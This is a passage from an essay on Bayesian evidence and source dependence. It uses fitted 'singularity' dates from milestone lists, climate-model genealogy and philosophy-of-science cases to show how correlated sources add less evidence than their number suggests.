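The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose someone gives the law a probability of 20% and the artefact 80%, which are odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is six times as probable under the law changes the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Evidence that is equally probable under both leaves the odds at 1 to 4, however striking it looks, because evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors" (*Inductive Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

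Multiplying the ratios for two pieces of evidence can give a badly wrong answer, as an example in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows. Half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the other suspects. Each clue therefore has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of La Jolla. Multiplying the ratios gives 2.25, which would raise the probability of a La Jolla murderer from 50% to 69%.

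But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others. The ratio for the two clues together is therefore 0.5, and the probability falls to 33%. The mistake is in the second factor, which should count only blond suspects, because we already know that the murderer is blond. A third of the blond suspects from La Jolla have type A blood, compared with all of those from elsewhere. The ratio for blood type is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the 1.5 for blond hair gives 0.5.

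For singularity dates, the correct second factor is:

P(second date | first date, law) / P(second date | first date, artefact)

The vertical bar means "given". We can ignore the first date in this formula only if the two dates are conditionally independent under both hypotheses. In other words, whether we assume the law or the artefact, knowing the first date doesn't help us predict the second.

Neither condition holds here. The law doesn't specify when the limit comes, so a first date of 2029 makes a second date near 2029 more probable. An artefact that put the first date in 2029 will probably put the second near 2029 too.

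### The match between 2029 and 2027

Nobody knows the probabilities that go into the formula, but trying different values shows which ones matter. Suppose first that the only alternative to the law is chance, and that chance is equally likely to put each date anywhere in the same century. The probability that the two dates fall within two years of each other is about 0.04. If the law gives such a match a probability of 0.3, the ratio is 7.5, and someone who gave the law a 20% probability before seeing the match should raise it to 65%.

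Now suppose the rival explanation is that both lists end in the 1990s with a last interval of 41 to 45 years, which largely fixes the date. We can roughly estimate the probability of a match in that case from the milestone of 1900, which only Modis included. If each compiler had tossed a coin to decide whether to include it, the fitted dates would have been equally likely to be 3, 21, 24 or 42 years apart. Only the 3-year gap is close to the match that Korotayev found, so the probability of a match that close is about 0.25, or perhaps 0.2 allowing for the compilers' other choices. The ratio is then 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and 20% rises only to 27%.

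The figure of 0.3 favors the law, because it requires each date to have a standard error of less than four years, while the scatter of the milestones implies about 17. With errors of 17 years, two dates would fall this close together only about 7% of the time, even if the law were real. The table gives the ratio for several combinations.

| Rival to the law | Probability of a match under the rival | Ratio if the law makes a match certain | Ratio if the law gives it 0.3 | Ratio if the law gives it 0.07 |
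|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date in a century | 0.04 | 25 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Any date from 1980 to 2040 | 0.07 | 14 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Two lists with the same last interval | 0.2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| The second list is a copy of the first | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

A ratio below 1 counts against the law. Agreeing dates can produce such a ratio if they agree more closely than a law with that much scatter would lead us to expect, since copying would explain that better. But 0.35 is probably too low. Modis and Panov would have had to decide about 1900 even if the law were true, because the law doesn't settle whether the aeroplane was a turning point. If their choices scatter the dates equally under both hypotheses, the match is equally probable under both and the ratio is 1.

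Korotayev could reply that he attributes much of the closeness to coincidence and relies only on rough agreement. But rough agreement is also easier to get by chance. If any gap of up to 25 years counts as a match, the probability of a match is about 0.7 under the law and 0.44 for two dates picked at random from a century. The ratio is then only 1.6, even when the alternative is pure chance.

The first date needs a ratio too, and it may favour the artefact, which tends to put the limit within a few decades of the compiler's own time. The law implies only that a limit exists, so someone who accepted the law before seeing the date would have had no reason to expect a limit within 35 years of the last milestone. A defender could answer that compiling such a list requires modern geology and archaeology, so every compiler was bound to live late in the sequence. That is reasonable, but it explains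 a limit within a few centuries better than one within a few decades.

The same method works for a third source, world population. Suppose that population has no connection with the milestones and that its limit could fall anywhere between 1980 and 2040, roughly the range of the published fits. The chance that it falls within two years of either 2027 or 2029 is then about 0.1. If a connection raises that chance to 0.3, the ratio is 3.

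This assumes there was only one population date to compare. If someone can choose from five unrelated fits and quote the best match, the chance that at least one matches is 0.41 if there is no connection and 0.83 if there is, so the ratio falls to 2. Even then, a match supports only a connection between population and human milestones.

### Fifteen lists that count as fewer than two

Kurzweil's chart showed fifteen lists, which sounds like far more evidence than Korotayev's two. How much more depends on whether the lists have the same errors. Suppose that n lists each give an estimate of the limit, that every estimate has an error of the same typical size σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. When we average the estimates, the unrelated parts of the errors partly cancel, but the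 shared part remains. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, is:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. The effective number of sources is the number of unrelated estimates that would give the same precision:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of lists | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
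| 15 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between lists, fifteen lists count as fewer than two independent lists, and even a million would not count as more than two. If one list gives the limit to within 17 years, fifteen independent lists would reduce the error to about four years, but fifteen lists with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to about 12.

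Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source to a decision maker can fall very rapidly. A later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), explains this result intuitively.

Nobody has published a value of ρ for the milestone lists, but their intervals allow a rough estimate. Since the first states, five intervals begin and end with corresponding milestones in both lists. The interval from classical Greece to the fall of Rome is 19% shorter than Korotayev's curve predicts in the Modis list and 24% shorter in the Panov list. The next interval, up to the Renaissance, is 23% longer than predicted in one and 14% longer in the other. Across all five intervals, the two lists' deviations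 from the curve have a correlation of about 0.9, which would make the two lists worth 1.05 independent ones.

Five pairs are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. The correlation between the dates themselves is also probably lower, because the compilers disagreed about 1900, which strongly affects the date. But even with a correlation of 0.5, the second list would add only a third as much evidence as an independent one.

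*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, much as lists are dependent when they share sources. If two people each judge a coin from ten tosses, and six of those tosses are the same, they have seen 14 different tosses between them, not 20. Anyone who combines their opinions has to know how many tosses they share. In Kurzweil's chart, Modis's list was an average of thirteen other lists, so it added no new data.

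The effective number only measures how precisely several lists locate a limit, assuming there is one. If every compiler has a habit that shifts the estimated limit 20 years later, the average will be 20 years too late, and the close agreement between the dates will make it look precise.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have a similar problem because they often average the results of many models, and research centres borrow code from one another. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that giving every model equal weight can bias the results towards code that many of them share. To measure this problem, researchers traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of them from an international comparison project whose rounds include CMIP5 and CMIP6. They concentrated on the code for atmospheric physics, because differences in how models treat clouds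 cause much of their disagreement about future warming.

Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, sorted climate models into 12 main families and found that models in the same family often have similar climate properties. They propose weighting models by family or by code, so that a widely used ancestor isn't counted many times. One of the properties they compared is climate sensitivity, which modellers measure by suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere and recording the temperature change after 150 simulated years (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024). Two rounds of model comparison, CMIP5 and CMIP6, gave different sensitivities. Weighting partly reconciled them, so some of the apparent change between rounds came from which families had the most members.

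The same approach works for singularity dates. Grouping the 18 calculations in the full table by their data gives nine families. Four calculations use world population and three use the Modis list. The Panov list, Coren's transitions, world output and the history of technology have two each, and Adams, Grinchenko and Schmidhuber have one each. Korotayev's three headline dates come from three different families, so counting each family once still leaves three dates.

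However, tracing ancestry is less informative for lists of milestones than for climate models. A climate model inherits its cloud physics through copied code, which others can check. But two historians can both treat the Middle Ages as a single period without copying from anyone in particular. A family tree would show their lists as unrelated, even though both contain the same error.

Stegenga and Menon point out that sources of evidence nearly always share some background theory, and that this does no harm if the theory is well established. Shared assumptions are a problem when they could be wrong, such as the assumption that there was no turning point between 1950 and the 1990s.

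### Two reports from the same source

Hudson (2026) notes in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* that people often think agreement gives a conclusion special support. Elliott Sober helped work out when independent reports strengthen one another, and Fitelson developed a general test in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*. Two results are independent evidence for a hypothesis if each supports it by the same amount whether or not we know the other. If two such results each support the hypothesis, they support it more strongly together than either does alone. Two results are sure to pass the test if they are independent of each other both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false.

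The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found that two reports from different sources are not always worth more than two from the same source. In their model, a reliable source always gives the true answer, and an unreliable one answers at random. Claveau (2013) re-examined their result in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and objected that faulty sources in science are rarely random. If a statistical program gives a misleading correlation, running it again on the same data will give the same one. He therefore modelled unreliable sources as having a fixed bias towards one answer.

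The table compares the two models when a claim starts at 50% probability, a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 20% chance of confirming the claim.

| Evidence | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One report that confirms the claim | 69% | 69% |
| A second from the same source | 88% | 69% |
| A second from a separate source | 84% | 84% |

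In the first model, a source's second report counts for more than its first, because a random source would seldom confirm the claim twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable. In Claveau's model, a second report from a biased source adds nothing, because the source would repeat itself anyway.

The sceptics accuse Modis and Panov of a bias, so Claveau's model fits the dispute better. If both men crowded events towards the present for the same reason, the second date added little or no evidence. But they may not share all their errors. Claveau gives the example of OPERA, an experiment that seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. A second team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not in the beam. Panov similarly used different sources from Modis and made his own judgements, but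 the two worked at nearly the same time, and Korotayev analysed both lists.

Claveau also modelled sources that are only partly independent. He found that making them more independent can weaken the support they give, but only if people consider each source less than 18% likely to be reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found inconsistencies in Claveau's measure of independence and proposed another that removes these exceptions. Above that threshold, both models support the ordinary view that more independent sources give stronger support.

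Evidence with a shared weakness can support a false conclusion or a true one, as two cases from Stegenga and Menon illustrate. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw small pouches inside bacteria with several kinds of microscope and took them for a new organ of the cell, the mesosome. The pouches turned out to be artefacts, and the observations had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six tests to argue that genes are made of DNA. Critics objected that all six used the same purified material, which might have contained up to 5% protein. The tests were indeed not independent, but the conclusion was correct.

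### The rivals that the Panov list rules out

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 noticed grains of pollen jiggling in water. He then tried other pollens and powdered minerals, which all moved too. These experiments were nearly identical, so their results were far from independent. But the other pollens ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later physicists could then argue that the cause was movement within the liquid.

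On Schupbach's account, a new result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis would lead us to expect it and a remaining rival explanation would not. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results, so ruling out an explanation that nobody believed adds almost nothing.

By this test, the Panov list does some useful work:

| Rival explanation of the Modis date | Does the Panov list rule it out? |
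|---|---|
| Modis's personal taste | Largely, since Panov chose his events separately |
| Modis's time bins | Yes, as the only cause, since Panov didn't use bins |
| Dates taken from Sagan's calendar | Yes, since Panov apparently didn't use it |
| More detail for the recent past | No, since both men wrote soon after 2000 |
| A last interval from 1950 to the 1990s | No, since both lists have one |
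| Traditional European periods | No, since both lists follow them |
| Korotayev's method of fitting | No, since he used it for both lists |

Korotayev therefore had reason to become more confident. But the match also strengthens the explanations that survive. Suppose that someone who knew only the Modis list gave the law 20%, looking back from the present 30%, and taste 50%. Using the earlier probabilities for a match:

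| Explanation | Before the match | Probability of a match | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of acceleration | 20% | 0.3 | 43% |
| Looking back from the present | 30% | 0.2 | 43% |
| The compiler's taste | 50% | 0.04 | 14% |

The law more than doubles in probability. The looking-back explanation also gains, and ends up exactly as probable as the law, while the taste explanation loses probability. The likelihood ratio for the law is 7.5 against taste, 1.5 against looking back, and 3 against the two together.

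The example also illustrates Schupbach's main objection to conditional independence. "There is no law" covers several possibilities, including looking back and taste. If there is no law, the first agreement makes looking back more probable than taste, which makes a further agreement more probable. So the agreements are not independent even if we assume there is no law. Stegenga and Menon accept that this kind of independence is hard to establish. They defend it as one set of conditions that guarantees extra support, but they don't think it gives agreement the special force people often attribute to it.

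If the match is equally probable under the law and under looking back, say 0.2 for each, the probability of the law reaches only 33%. More agreeing lists of the same kind would eventually rule out taste, but the odds between the law and looking back would stay at 2 to 3, so the probability of the law could not rise above 40%.

A list from another century could change those odds more than another recent one. Suppose someone found a good list of human milestones compiled around 1800, and its fitted limit fell within 50 years of 2027. That result might have a probability of 0.6 if the law holds and 0.05 if the limit only reflects the compiler looking back from 1800, which gives a ratio of 12. About six more lists from around 2000, with a ratio of 1.5 each, would add as much, but only if their ratios could be multiplied.
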